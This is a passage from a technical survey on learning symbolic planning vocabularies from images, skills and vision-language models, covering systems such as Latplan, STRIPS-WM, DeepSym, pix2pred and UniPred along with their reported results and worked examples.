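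In practice, m sometimes reverses the order, which makes the action flip a bit. PDDL can express a flip only if the program splits the action into two versions, so an action that flips k bits becomes 2ᵏ actions. Splitting increased one Sokoban model from 1,115 actions to 47,451.

### How often the plans work

Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on image versions of the 8-puzzle, a 15-puzzle made from a photograph of a mandrill, Lights Out with 25 lamps, a visually distorted Lights Out, a rendered table with four blocks, and Sokoban. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of images for the 8-puzzle and each Lights Out game and 20,000 for the others. Lights Out has 33.5 million states, so the model had to generalise far beyond its examples. In most test problems the goal was 7 or 14 moves from the start. The researchers checked whether each plan was valid by running handwritten checkers on the decoded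 images. Each row of the table gives results for 40 problems, using the heuristic that led to the most valid plans.

| Problem set | Valid plans, AMA3+ | Valid plans, AMA4+ | Of these, shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Distorted Lights Out | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 39 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 39 | 33 | 11 |
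| Blocks | 1 | 33 | not measured |
| Sokoban | 14 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 213 | 256 | 167 |

Better preconditions accounted for most of the improvement on the block and Sokoban problems. The newer version did worse on the 15-puzzle because 8 of its 40 plans were invalid. The heuristic cut search time by roughly a factor of ten. This speedup was not guaranteed, because planning researchers had developed their heuristics for descriptions written by people.

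Latplan did badly on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with four disks and four towers, although this puzzle has only 256 valid states. One likely reason is that the autoencoder saw few images with the smallest disk near the top. Latplan also fails on digits that are rotated or in different handwriting, and adding a block requires retraining from scratch.

### Plans through impossible scenes

The table also shows only Latplan's best results, because Asai and colleagues trained each model with 30 combinations of settings and reported the most successful one for each puzzle. Takata and Fukunaga (2023), in *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, trained AMA4+ on the 8-puzzle with 60 combinations and tested each resulting model on the same 20 problems. With three of these models, the planner found valid plans of the shortest possible length for all 20 problems. With another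 26, it found no valid plans, although with one of those it returned a plan for every problem, all of them invalid.

The invalid plans pass through scenes that cannot exist. In one example, the seventh image contains two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6. A real 8-puzzle allows at most four moves at a time, but in a learned model the largest number of moves from a single state averaged about 125. With so many false moves available, the planner easily finds a path through an impossible state. A user cannot just try different settings until the plans are valid, because checking validity automatically takes detailed knowledge of the puzzle, and anyone with that knowledge would have little need for Latplan.

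Takata and Fukunaga changed the search instead. Sliding a tile moves pixels around but doesn't create or destroy them, so a valid image should have roughly the same overall pixel statistics as the goal image. Their method decodes each state during the search, compares its pixel statistics with those of the goal image, and explores the closest matches first. It found significantly more valid plans on tile puzzles and Towers of Hanoi. But the search no longer favours short plans, and the assumption doesn't hold in Lights Out, where every move changes the amount of white in the image. Because the method checks images one at a time, it also can't detect an impossible move between two possible scenes. In the grid, it could rule out an image with two agents, but not a jump from the door straight to the pickaxe.

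### STRIPS-WM

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) also labels each pair of images with a number that identifies the action the robot took. One number might stand for picking up the banana from slot 4. The learner isn't told what the numbers mean, only that the same number always refers to the same action, so it no longer has to work out the set of actions. Learning then has three stages.

First, a network assigns a discrete code to each image. It learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action number without reconstructing pixels, so the codes need not store details that don't affect the results of actions. To prevent the network from giving every image the same code, training also requires it to infer the action from the codes before and after it. Images with the same code become one node in a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow between nodes.

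A constraint solver called CP-SAT then gives every node a string of bits and every action a list of preconditions and effects. Each action must be possible wherever it occurs in the data, and its effects should produce the bits of the next node. Many solutions meet these requirements, so the solver looks for one with few preconditions and effects. Finally, an image classifier learns to predict the bits, and a breadth-first search finds the plan.

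The recorded transitions are not enough to learn preconditions, since an action with no preconditions is consistent with all of them. Ajith and Chamzas therefore treat an action that never occurs at a node as impossible there, but let the solver make exceptions with a penalty. When they removed this rule in the two table-setting tasks, the solver assigned only two different bit strings across all the nodes, and no plan succeeded. In the simulated task, the number of unrecorded node-action pairs that the model allowed rose from 9 to 6,864.

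The experiments covered a block-stacking task with 16 states and a dinner table with five objects and seven places, both in simulation and in real photographs. Ajith and Chamzas tested 200 pairs of images for each distance between start and goal. Every plan succeeded in the block task and on the real photographs, but the success rate on the simulated dinner table fell at longer distances. On the photographs, the network produced 111 codes for 71 actual states, and the solver merged them into 71 bit strings. Searching the graph without this merging succeeded in 93.5% of cases, compared with 100% after it.

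An adapted 2020 version of Latplan, which also received the action numbers, distinguished only 13 of the 16 block states and solved 67 of 600 problems. Applying the constraint solver to the same 13 states raised this to 113. The better actions helped, but a solver can't separate states that the encoder has merged. The comparison didn't include AMA4+, which had improved greatly on blocks, so STRIPS-WM's advantage over the best version of Latplan is unknown.

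The success rates also apply only to the parts of each task that appear in the data. One dinner-table plan took 20 actions instead of 4 because the shorter route passes through an arrangement missing from the data. In a physics simulation with a robot arm, the system could recover from a failed grasp by taking a new image and planning again, but if the robot left an object between two slots, the classifier became unreliable and the system couldn't recover.

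### What the bits leave out

Latplan and STRIPS-WM both assume that the current image shows everything the planner needs. The grid task violates this assumption. An encoder that processes one image at a time can't produce a bit for Visited(lava), so either system could plan a route to the pickaxe but not the complete task of visiting three items.

They also assume that each action has one certain outcome. Suppose the agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. Latplan infers actions from before-and-after pairs, so it could learn "move" and "slip" as two separate actions, and the planner would always choose "move" even though the agent can't control whether it slips. STRIPS-WM would record two results for the same action number, and no single STRIPS action can produce both.

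An RL agent would have trouble even collecting similar data. Latplan's training pairs came from generators that sampled evenly from all the puzzle's states, whereas an agent that explores sees some states often and others rarely.

The main obstacle to specifying a task is that the bits have no names. A Latplan goal is a complete image, so a user can't ask for "any arrangement with tiles 0, 1 and 2 in the right places". The PDDL files from STRIPS-WM have the same limitation. In one file, picking up the banana from slot 4 requires b6, b12 and b32. Ajith and Chamzas added the action names for readability, but the propositions are still only numbered, and b6 means something else in another task.

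In the grid, there may be no bit for the door. The door, the lava, the gem and the pickaxe never move, so the decoder can draw them in every image without any information from the encoder. The bits only have to record the agent's position, so "the agent is at the door" is one of 30 patterns. To write F pickaxe ∧ F lava ∧ F door, a designer would have to encode an image of the agent at each item and note the resulting pattern. Three labelled images would be enough here if the codes are stable. In a room where the furniture and lighting also change, thousands of patterns could mean "at the door", and the designer would need enough labelled examples to train a classifier on the bits, whereas predicates proposed by a vision-language model already come with names.

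## Learning propositions from what the agent's skills require and change

Latplan's bits have to hold enough detail to redraw the whole image, including detail that no action depends on. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts from the agent's skills instead. It compares three robots that must fetch a key and open a lock: one in a small grid, one in a much larger grid, and a physical robot with cameras and motors. If each robot already has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, the same four propositions are enough for planning in all three cases: the robot is near the key, the robot is next to the lock, the robot holds the key, and the lock is open. Planning is therefore no harder with the larger grid or the cameras, although the skills are harder to build.

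### Which sets of states a planner needs

Every skill o has a start set I(o), the states in which the agent can begin it. A symbol names a set of states and comes with a classifier that tests whether a state belongs to that set. Joining two symbols with "and" gives the intersection of their sets, and applying "not" to a symbol gives the complement of its set.

Suppose the agent is somewhere in a set of states Z and considers doing o₁ and then o₂. It can be certain of starting o₁ only if every state in Z is in the start set I(o₁), that is, Z ⊆ I(o₁). Let the image Im(Z, o₁) be the set of all states the agent might be in after doing o₁ from Z. The agent can be certain of starting o₂ only if Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I(o₂). For a longer plan, set Z₀ = Z and Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ). The plan is feasible if and only if Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ I(oⱼ) for every step j. Start sets and images are therefore enough to determine whether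 any sequence of the skills is feasible. The same test covers the goal if it is treated as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states.

Plans with a single skill show why the start sets are also necessary. The plan "do o" from state s is feasible exactly when s is in I(o), so a vocabulary that doesn't distinguish a state inside I(o) from one outside it gives the wrong answer for one of them. Two-skill plans extend the argument to images, although strictly planning only requires determining which start sets contain the image, and Konidaris and colleagues rely on this weaker requirement.

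The symbols are necessary and sufficient only for determining whether the agent can carry out any given plan from any given set of starting states. An agent with a single task could manage with fewer symbols, and a designer who also cares about what happens while the plan runs may need more.

### What the skills have to be like

Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, because a skill that takes every starting state to its own unrelated end state can only be described by listing every pair of states. The method therefore relies on subgoal skills, which end in the same set of states, called the effect set, wherever they start. In the strong version of this condition, the image always equals the effect set. The weak version allows the end states to differ in ways that never affect which skills can follow. For example, a robot hand may stop slightly to the left or right of a button depending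 on where it started, as long as it can press the button from both positions.

Most skills change only some variables. Picking up a cup, for example, doesn't move the furniture. The method therefore also allows skills that bring some variables to a subgoal and leave the others unchanged. The variables a skill changes are its mask. The method computes the image of a set X by removing every restriction that X places on the variables in the mask, then intersecting the result with the effect set. STRIPS actions likewise leave every proposition not listed in their effects unchanged.

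A skill that violates the condition can often be split into versions that satisfy it. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room for each door, so it can be split into one version per door, each with its own effect set. This requires many versions when the result depends closely on the starting point. In the grid, "move one cell left" would need a separate version for every starting column.

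### A worked example with two skills

In a variant of this example, a key replaces the pickaxe and the door is locked. With columns counted from the left and rows from the top, the door is at (1, 3), the lava at (2, 3), the empty cell at (3, 3) and the key at (4, 3). A state consists of the agent's column c and row r, a bit k that is 1 if the agent has the key, and a bit d that is 1 if the door is open. The skill take-key can start in any state. It walks the agent to (4, 3) and picks up the key if the agent doesn't already have it. The skill open-door can start in any state in which the agent has the key. It walks the agent to the door and opens it.

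The agent tries its skills in various states and keeps a record.

| State before (c, r, k, d) | Skill tried | Could it start? | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | open-door | no | – |
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | take-key | yes | (4, 3, 1, 0) |
| (4, 3, 1, 0) | open-door | yes | (1, 3, 1, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1, 1) | take-key | yes | (4, 3, 1, 1) |
| (4, 3, 0, 0) | open-door | no | – |

1. Train a start classifier for each skill. For open-door it should learn k = 1. The last row is important here, because without it the agent's position would explain the data just as well as the key.
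2. Find the masks. Take-key changes c, r and k, while open-door changes c, r and d. Variables that the same skills change form a group, which gives {c, r}, {k} and {d}.
3. Learn the effect sets and divide them by group. Take-key yields s1, "the position is (4, 3)", and s2, "k = 1". Open-door yields s3, "the position is (1, 3)", and s4, "d = 1".
4. Write the actions. A skill adds its own symbols and deletes any others that concern only the variables it has overwritten.

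The resulting PDDL file contains two actions:

- take-key: no preconditions; add s1 and s2; delete s3
- open-door: precondition s2; add s3 and s4; delete s1

Suppose the goal is s4, and the agent may start in any state with k = 0 and d = 0. Open-door can't come first, because these states are not in its start set. Take-key can, and its image is the single state (4, 3, 1, 0), which is in the start set of open-door. Take-key followed by open-door is therefore a feasible plan. The planner no longer needs the classifiers to establish this, because the add list and the precondition are enough, but the agent still needs them to determine which symbols hold when it starts.

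Konidaris and colleagues did the same by hand for a simulated playroom with 20 skills and 33 numbers per state, and obtained 20 symbols. A standard planner then found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds, while a simple search that worked directly with the sets took over 3 seconds.

### When the sets are only approximately right

Learning the sets from data caused an error in the same playroom. The hand can press a button from up to 0.05 units away on either side, and the skill that moves it there stops anywhere within that range. The learned start classifier for pressing one button ended at about 0.046 on one side, so the moving skill's effect set was no longer a subset of the pressing skill's start set. A planner would have rejected a sequence that works.

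Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. The start classifier now returns p(s, o), the probability that skill o can start in state s, and the effect set becomes a distribution over end states. If Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution of states after the first j − 1 skills, the probability that the agent can carry out the whole plan is

Πⱼ ∫ p(s, oⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds.

Suppose take-key fails to pick up the key in 10% of attempts, and the start classifier for open-door returns 0.98 with the key and 0.02 without it. Take-key can always start, so the estimated probability that both skills can start is 1 × (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.884. The classifier's errors and the skill's unreliability both lower this estimate, but neither makes the planner discard the plan.

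The method was tested in the Treasure Game, a platform game with handles, doors, a key and a treasure. The agent had nine handwritten skills and ran them 4,000 times in total, choosing at random each time. Clustering split the skills into 39 versions, from which the method built 30 symbols and 345 action rules. One rule gives a jump from a central block a 53% chance of reaching the ledge. The shortest solution takes 42 skill executions, or about 3,800 basic moves, and a planner solved the game in less than a fifth of a second. The classifiers overgeneralised, so many rules describe positions inside solid blocks, but this did no harm because the agent can't reach them.

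### From depth images to symbols

The Treasure Game gave the agent nine numbers, such as its coordinates and the angles of the handles. Learning from pixels takes an extra step, because clustering and estimating distributions work poorly on raw images. For a physical robot, Konidaris and colleagues turned depth images into three-dimensional grids of filled and empty space, then compressed these to 15 numbers with a standard statistical method. The robot's position and joint angles brought the total to 30.

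The robot had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It couldn't open either one while holding the bottle, a light inside the cupboard blinded its camera, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. The researchers didn't write these facts down for the robot. The method produced 12 actions from 167 skill executions, which the researchers selected by hand to cover the possibilities. When asked to bring the bottle to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, opened the door, and then went back for the bottle. Finding this plan took 5 milliseconds.

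The compression also left false rules, including one that gives driving to the cupboard a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. The method assumes that the current state shows everything relevant, so the researchers had to fill in hidden parts of the scene from earlier images.

### Training a network to predict effects

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to both compress the input and find the symbols. An encoder turns a depth image of an object into a few bits, using the same Gumbel-softmax technique as Latplan. A decoder receives the bits and the robot's action and predicts the outcome, such as how far the object will move. The bits therefore only need to record what affects the outcome. The number of bits grows until the predictions stop improving, and a decision tree then converts the network's predictions into rules for a probabilistic planner.

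In simulation, a robot arm poked spheres, cubes, cups and cylinders of various sizes from the front, the side and the top. Two bits were enough to give spheres, cups and sideways cylinders their own codes, while cubes and upright cylinders shared the fourth because they respond to poking in the same way. The network put 98.5% of objects in the expected category, compared with 88.3% for clustering the output of a similar network without bits. With a two-bit autoencoder like Latplan's, every type of object had the same most common code, so the codes did little to tell the types apart.

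The next task was to build towers of a given height. The planner found a feasible plan for 95% of 20 problems and the robot succeeded on 70%, compared with 25% and 15% for the clustering method. In a separate test, the robot succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts to stack four objects to a height of four, but in only 32% when it had to fit them inside one another. People had to add propositions for counting height because the training data contained no towers.

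In a version of the 8-puzzle, sliding a tile affects only the empty square and its neighbour, so the 13-bit encoder captured little about the rest of the board. With goals four steps away, 89% of the plans moved the empty square to the right place but did not account for the other tiles. Predicting the next effect is easier than meeting the requirement in the feasibility proof, which covers whole sequences. A 13-bit autoencoder produced no plans, though 13 bits are too few to represent the entire puzzle.

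### When discrete symbols are too coarse

Some skills don't fit a manageable number of effect sets. A skill that rolls a ball a fixed distance has a different result for every starting point. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, therefore map each state s to a short vector φ(s) of ordinary numbers. It must satisfy two conditions for every skill o:

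- T(s′ | s, o) = T(s′ | φ(s), o), so the vector predicts the result of the skill as well as the full state does.
- Pr(o can start | s) = Pr(o can start | φ(s)).

They prove that simulated sequences of skills have the same distribution as real ones if and only if φ meets these conditions. They also show that a finite set of abstract states is enough exactly when the strong subgoal condition holds, which makes the earlier theory a special case.

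A learned φ is approximate. If its predicted transitions are off by at most √ε_T and its rewards by at most √ε_R, the error in the value of any policy is at most (√ε_R + γV_max√ε_T) / (1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 1, exact rewards and a transition error of 0.01, the bound is 0.09, so small errors can add up over a long plan.

In a pinball game seen from above as pixels, the learned vector kept the ball's position and dropped its velocity, which the skills did not need. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, it kept the position and orientation but dropped details of the joints. The maze agent, which practised inside the abstract model, learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, which also learn from simulated experience. In pinball, planning with the model only matched an agent that learned directly in the game. The vectors aren't propositions,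 so a reward machine would still need a classifier to turn them into propositions.

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) keeps the propositions and adds a more precise model to check the plans. A simulated arm rearranges two to four blocks. The system receives the blocks' positions and types, so it doesn't have to interpret images. A network similar to DeepSym uses 160,000 interactions to learn bits for single blocks and for pairs. The method also counts how often each action led to each result. Planning has three stages.

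1. The system draws 100 versions of the PDDL file, each with one possible result per action, and runs a classical planner on all of them.
2. It takes the plans in order of how often they came up. A second network, which has no binary bottleneck, predicts where the blocks will end up, and the system accepts the first plan that should finish within 7 cm of the goal.
3. If no plan passes, it searches over predicted block positions, which is slower.

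The table shows how often the blocks ended up within 5 cm of their targets. The two right-hand columns come from a smaller set of problems.

| Actions used to create the goal | Symbols, most common result only | Symbols, 100 versions | All three stages | All three stages, with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 | 34% | 44% | 74% | 85% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 67% | 80% |
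| 5 | 22% | 29% | 60% | 72% |

The symbols mainly make planning faster. Planning with them solved about 60% of the problems, generally the easier ones, in an average of 0.006 seconds, while the slow search took 0.93 seconds on the same problems. With four blocks, the full system averaged 4.75 seconds and the slow search alone averaged 8.58, with no significant difference in success. The check was fairly reliable, since 94.2% of the plans it accepted worked and 90.9% of those it rejected would have failed.

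### Distinctions that no skill makes

In the worked example, neither skill has to start or end on the lava, so the lava gets no symbol. The shortest route from the key to the door crosses it. A designer can't write G ¬lava in this vocabulary to keep the agent off the lava, and the plan will still pass the feasibility test. Adding a skill that walks to the lava would produce a symbol for standing on it, but the agent would still cross the lava during open-door, because the planner only checks the states between skills.

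The theory implies that the symbols an agent needs depend on its skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that needs symbols such as "at the left wall" if its skills drive it to the middle of each wall, but "in the lower left corner" if they make it follow the walls, even though the room is the same. Their bottle-moving robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard" and instead used "the bottle is not in the cooler" together with an empty gripper, which fails if somebody takes the bottle away.

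The construction can miss even a distinction that a skill needs, because it takes its symbols from the effects of skills and then writes the preconditions in those symbols. Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, tested it on a row of light bulbs where one bulb lights up only if its neighbour is off. The environment sometimes switched the bulbs off, but none of the agent's skills did, so the method had no symbol for "off" and the PDDL file omitted the precondition. In another test, a skill turned on two bulbs, but the decision tree used only one of them, and the file wrongly listed the other as switched off. A tighter description of the effect sets fixed this error but did not add the missing symbol.

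One reply is to give the agent more skills. DeepSym ignored the size of cups until the robot learned to stack objects, then acquired a bit for whether an object fits inside the cup below it. In the system that Oddi and colleagues used, the agent finds its own goals and practises skills for reaching them, so people don't have to anticipate every skill. The agent can still only learn to make changes that are within its power.

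*Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposes alternating between learning skills and rebuilding the symbols. In its example, a robot moves an apple between two boxes. The robot starts with five skills, merges some of them, and ends with a single skill and two propositions, one for each box. The loop removes distinctions as it builds higher levels, but it keeps the lower ones. When the current level can't express the start or the goal, the planner moves down, if necessary as far as the original states. This helps with a stated goal, but the planner doesn't move down to account for an unstated wish to avoid the lava.

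Learning new skills and symbols also takes data, and much of what is learned may not transfer to other tasks. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies lack of generality as a major shortcoming of the 2018 framework, because its symbols are tied to the current task. For example, if the key moves to another cell, s1 still refers to (4, 3).

A designer can also add the missing distinction directly. Since the theory treats a goal as a skill that can start only in certain states, the designer can add "the agent is on the lava" to the vocabulary in the same way, without any behaviour attached. The designer must first notice that the lava matters and supply a classifier that recognises it in images. To enforce G ¬lava, the designer would also have to break open-door into shorter skills or train it to go around the lava.

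## Using vision-language models to propose and evaluate predicates for planning

A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of images and text, can look at pictures of a robot at work and propose a predicate such as Holding(robot, cup). It can then serve as the predicate's classifier by answering whether the predicate is true in a new picture. Its predicates have ordinary names that a designer can use in a goal or a formula, unlike Latplan's numbered bits.

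### How the search drops a redundant predicate

Most of these systems work in four steps.

1. A VLM or a text-only language model proposes predicates after receiving demonstrations or failed attempts.
2. A classifier, often the VLM itself, gives every predicate a truth value in every image.
3. A program compares the values before and after each skill and writes the action descriptions.
4. A search keeps the small subset of predicates with which the planner works best.

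The search usually relies on a score J that Tom Silver and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a set of predicates Ψ, J(Ψ) is low if the planner, using the actions learned over Ψ, reproduces the demonstrated plans and expands few states along the way. The search starts from the predicates that appear in the goals. In each round it adds the candidate

ψ* = argmin J(Ψ ∪ {ψ}),

and it stops when J no longer falls by more than a set threshold.

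Suppose that in the earlier grid with a key and a locked door, the agent does take-key and then open-door in each of three demonstrations, and the goal predicate Open(door) is given. The VLM proposes HasKey, CarryingKey and OnLava. It labels HasKey correctly throughout, but in one demonstration it fails to detect the key in the agent's hand and labels CarryingKey false. To keep the arithmetic simple, let J be the number of states the planner expands, plus 100 if its plan differs from the demonstrated one.

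| Predicates added to Open(door) | Learned precondition of open-door | Plan found | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | open-door | 101 |
| OnLava | none | open-door | 101 |
| CarryingKey | none | open-door | 101 |
| HasKey | HasKey | take-key, open-door | 2 |
| HasKey, OnLava | HasKey | take-key, open-door | 2 |

CarryingKey fails because it holds before open-door in only two of the three demonstrations, too few for the program to treat it as a precondition. The search therefore adds HasKey in the first round. In the second round, no remaining candidate lowers J, so the search stops. Even with perfect labels, the search would not have added CarryingKey once HasKey was in the set, because it would only repeat the same precondition.

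OnLava is dropped too, because it doesn't help the planner reach the door. A designer who wants G ¬lava would have to add the predicate back by hand, though the VLM has already supplied its name and a way to check it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) uses a different score and no language model. It clusters the numerical features in robot demonstrations to get candidate predicates, then chooses a subset that divides the demonstrations finely without making the actions too complicated. The system then learns one skill for each action.

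### From Pixels to Predicates

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents pix2pred, a system that learns from 3 to 12 short demonstrations. Each demonstration consists of images taken before and after every skill, the names of the skills, and a description of each object. People also supply the skills and the predicates needed to state the goals.

The VLM receives a whole demonstration at once and lists every fact that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms. For one cooking demonstration it proposed cooked(patty), grilled(patty), prepared(patty), raw(patty) and uncooked(patty). It deliberately proposes too many predicates because the search can discard a bad one but can't add a missing one. A program then replaces the specific objects with variables.

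The same VLM labels the images, and an answer of "unknown" counts as false. For every image after the first, it also receives the previous image, the previous labels and the name of the skill the robot or person has just carried out. It must first describe the changes it predicts and then those visible in the images. This made the labels much more accurate, but a label can partly reflect the name of the skill, since "cooked" is a good guess after a skill called Cook even without the image.

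Labelling errors make identical transitions look different, and a naive learner would create a separate action for each. In simulation, pix2pred therefore accepts a precondition that holds in 80% of the relevant transitions and deletes any action that covers less than 5% of a skill's uses.

Athalye and colleagues tested the system on a Spot robot with two tasks, wiping a cluttered table and operating a juicer. The demonstrations were pictures taken from the viewpoint of a person doing the task. The test tasks introduced new objects, rooms and goals. In one, the eraser started inside a narrow bin, so the robot had to empty the bin before it could wipe. The system produced correct plans in all 15 table trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. ViLa, which has a VLM plan directly, had the same demonstrations in its prompt and produced correct plans in 11 table trials and 5 juicer trials.

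In simulation, pix2pred did best on four of five sets of tasks. ViLa roughly matched it on a kitchen task that takes two actions, but fell far behind on burger-making tasks that take 15 or more. In about half of the burger tests, the robot started with something already in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. ViLa tried to pick up the next item anyway. Pix2pred had learned a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the held item down first.

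Without the search for a subset of predicates, the system solved nothing, because the VLM usually proposed over 100 predicates and the actions learned over all of them fitted only the training examples. Letting the VLM choose the subset worked better than using all the predicates but worse than the search. In the burger tasks, the VLM kept both Raw(patty) and Cooked(patty), and both Whole(lettuce) and Chopped(lettuce).

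Because the demonstrations contain only successes, anything that always happened to be true before a skill was used can become a precondition. For example, one learned action for the juicer lets the robot put a container under the waste valve only if the container is plastic.

### Predicates written as programs

An agent that also experiences failures can rule out some of these accidental preconditions. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries out its skills and compares the attempts that work with those that don't. Its predicates are short programs that can query a VLM when the robot's own measurements aren't enough. For example, a program for Holding(cup) could return false if a sensor shows that the gripper is open, and otherwise query the VLM about the camera image.

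Liang and colleagues compared the method with hierarchical RL, direct planning by a VLM and purely symbolic predicate invention in five simulated robot domains. It needed less experience and did better on tasks unlike its training tasks. *ExoPredicator* (2025) reuses the approach for environments that also change without the robot's involvement. It keeps unused candidates available for later rounds, so a predicate that was useless for the first tasks can still enter the vocabulary. However, it simplifies perception, so its results provide little evidence of how well the predicates work on images.

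### Training a classifier from what the skills change

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, a system that trains its own classifiers instead of relying on a VLM to label images. Its inputs are demonstrations, a list of skills, the goal predicates and any predicates that never change, such as an object's colour. A language model adds new predicates to an incomplete PDDL file and guesses how each skill affects them. For each predicate, the guess is a list with one entry per skill: +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

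For HandEmpty, the entry for picking something up is −1 and the entry for putting it down is +1. These entries replace human labels. If a skill's entry t for a fact is −1 or +1, the classifier should output (1 − t)/2 before the skill and (1 + t)/2 after it. For picking up, this gives 1 before and 0 after. If the entry is 0, the training loss penalises any difference between the two outputs.

A wrong guess about how an action changes a predicate often leads to a contradiction. Suppose the language model proposes that putting something down leaves HandEmpty unchanged, and the robot picks up a toy, puts it down and picks up another. HandEmpty must be false after the first pick and, under this proposal, still false after the robot puts the toy down, but the second pick requires it to be true. No classifier can satisfy all three conditions, so the loss stays high. The language model then receives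 a score based on the loss and proposes another pattern.

The selection step also handles conditions that cover several objects. For example, the robot may wipe the table only when no toys are left on it. Putting a toy in the box makes this condition true only if it was the last toy on the table, so the condition can't go in the action's add list. UniPred updates OnTable for each toy and then calculates whether any toy is still on the table.

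The main comparison is with IVNTR, an earlier method that trains similar classifiers but searches for the effect patterns without a language model. The table gives success rates on simulated test tasks, which had more objects or different starting positions than the training tasks.

| Task | UniPred | IVNTR | Learning time, UniPred | Learning time, IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
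| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |
| Packing | 100% | 0% | 61 min | – |
| Table cleaning | 93.4% | 0% | 13 min | – |

The language model mostly saves time. The zero success rates come from IVNTR's selection step. When Wang and colleagues replaced that step with UniPred's, IVNTR's success rate on table cleaning rose to 91.6%. The language model's first PDDL file, used without refinement, had an average success rate of 25.0% on four of the tasks, compared with 94.2% for the full method.

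Wang and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations for each of two tasks to test performance on real camera images. UniPred produced feasible plans for 92% of test cases in table cleaning and 98% in retrieving objects from clutter. Pix2pred could not learn usable actions because it failed to propose the predicate HandEmpty and labelled the cluttered scenes inconsistently. When given correct predicates by hand, it reached 33.3% in table cleaning and 18.0% in retrieval. When also given some correct labels, it reached 73.3% and 87.3%.

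These numbers differ greatly from the 15 out of 15 in pix2pred's own table task. For that task, Athalye and colleagues supplied the HandEmpty predicate because Spot's hand is out of view of its cameras. UniPred's classifiers also trained on demonstrations from the test domain, whereas pix2pred used GPT-4o without such training. A newer VLM might narrow the gap.

On the physical robot, success at a task earned a score of 1 on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 and 0.87 on the two tasks. A person choosing the skills scored 0.87 and 0.95, so the skills and the perception system accounted for part of UniPred's shortfall from a perfect score.

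### Relational concepts for a logic-based policy

Predicates can also feed directly into an RL agent's policy. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained Atari agents with rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". In earlier work, people wrote a separate "left of" function for each game because its useful meaning varies. In Kangaroo, the player must also be on the same platform as the ladder. In Skiing, the player has to start turning before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should already be true when the player is still some distance uphill.

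GRAIL replaces each handwritten function with a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a truth value from 0 to 1. The object positions come from the game's memory, so GRAIL doesn't have to find objects in the image. People still supply the list of predicates, and a language model writes the rules.

Reward alone doesn't fix what the networks mean, and Shindo and colleagues point out that "left" and "right" could end up swapped. They therefore had a language model write a generic Python function for each concept and added a second term to the training loss:

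L = L_RL + c(1 − κt/T) L_align.

L_align measures the disagreement between the network and the Python function on a 49 by 49 grid of positions, c sets its weight, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. With κ = 1, the term fades to zero by the end of training, leaving reward to refine the concept.

In versions of the games without enemies, the agents achieved the following average scores.

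| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten functions | 3683 | 983 |
| Claude's functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Reward alone | 1280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with Claude's functions | 3625 | 981 |

Neither source of supervision was enough in Kangaroo, but together they nearly matched the handwritten functions. In Seaquest, reward alone came almost as close.

The results were less clear in the full games, where Shindo and colleagues froze the concepts and trained a neural policy alongside the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's functions scored highest but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with handwritten concepts. In Seaquest, the agent with handwritten concepts scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's functions averaged 1.05 such rescues.

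To judge whether the concepts matched their names, Shindo and colleagues drew heatmaps of where each one was true. In the best Kangaroo run, "left of the ladder" covered a band along the ladder's own platform, as intended. In other cases it was also true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was skewed towards the top platform, where the largest reward was. Such errors typically occurred when c was too low. There is no overall score for how well the concepts match their names. L_align can't serve as one because the Python functions were only a rough version of what the designer wanted, and performance in Kangaroo improved as the concepts moved away from them.

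### Building the planner's initial state

If people have written the predicates and actions, the VLM only needs to determine which facts hold at the start. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, a household agent does this by exploring.

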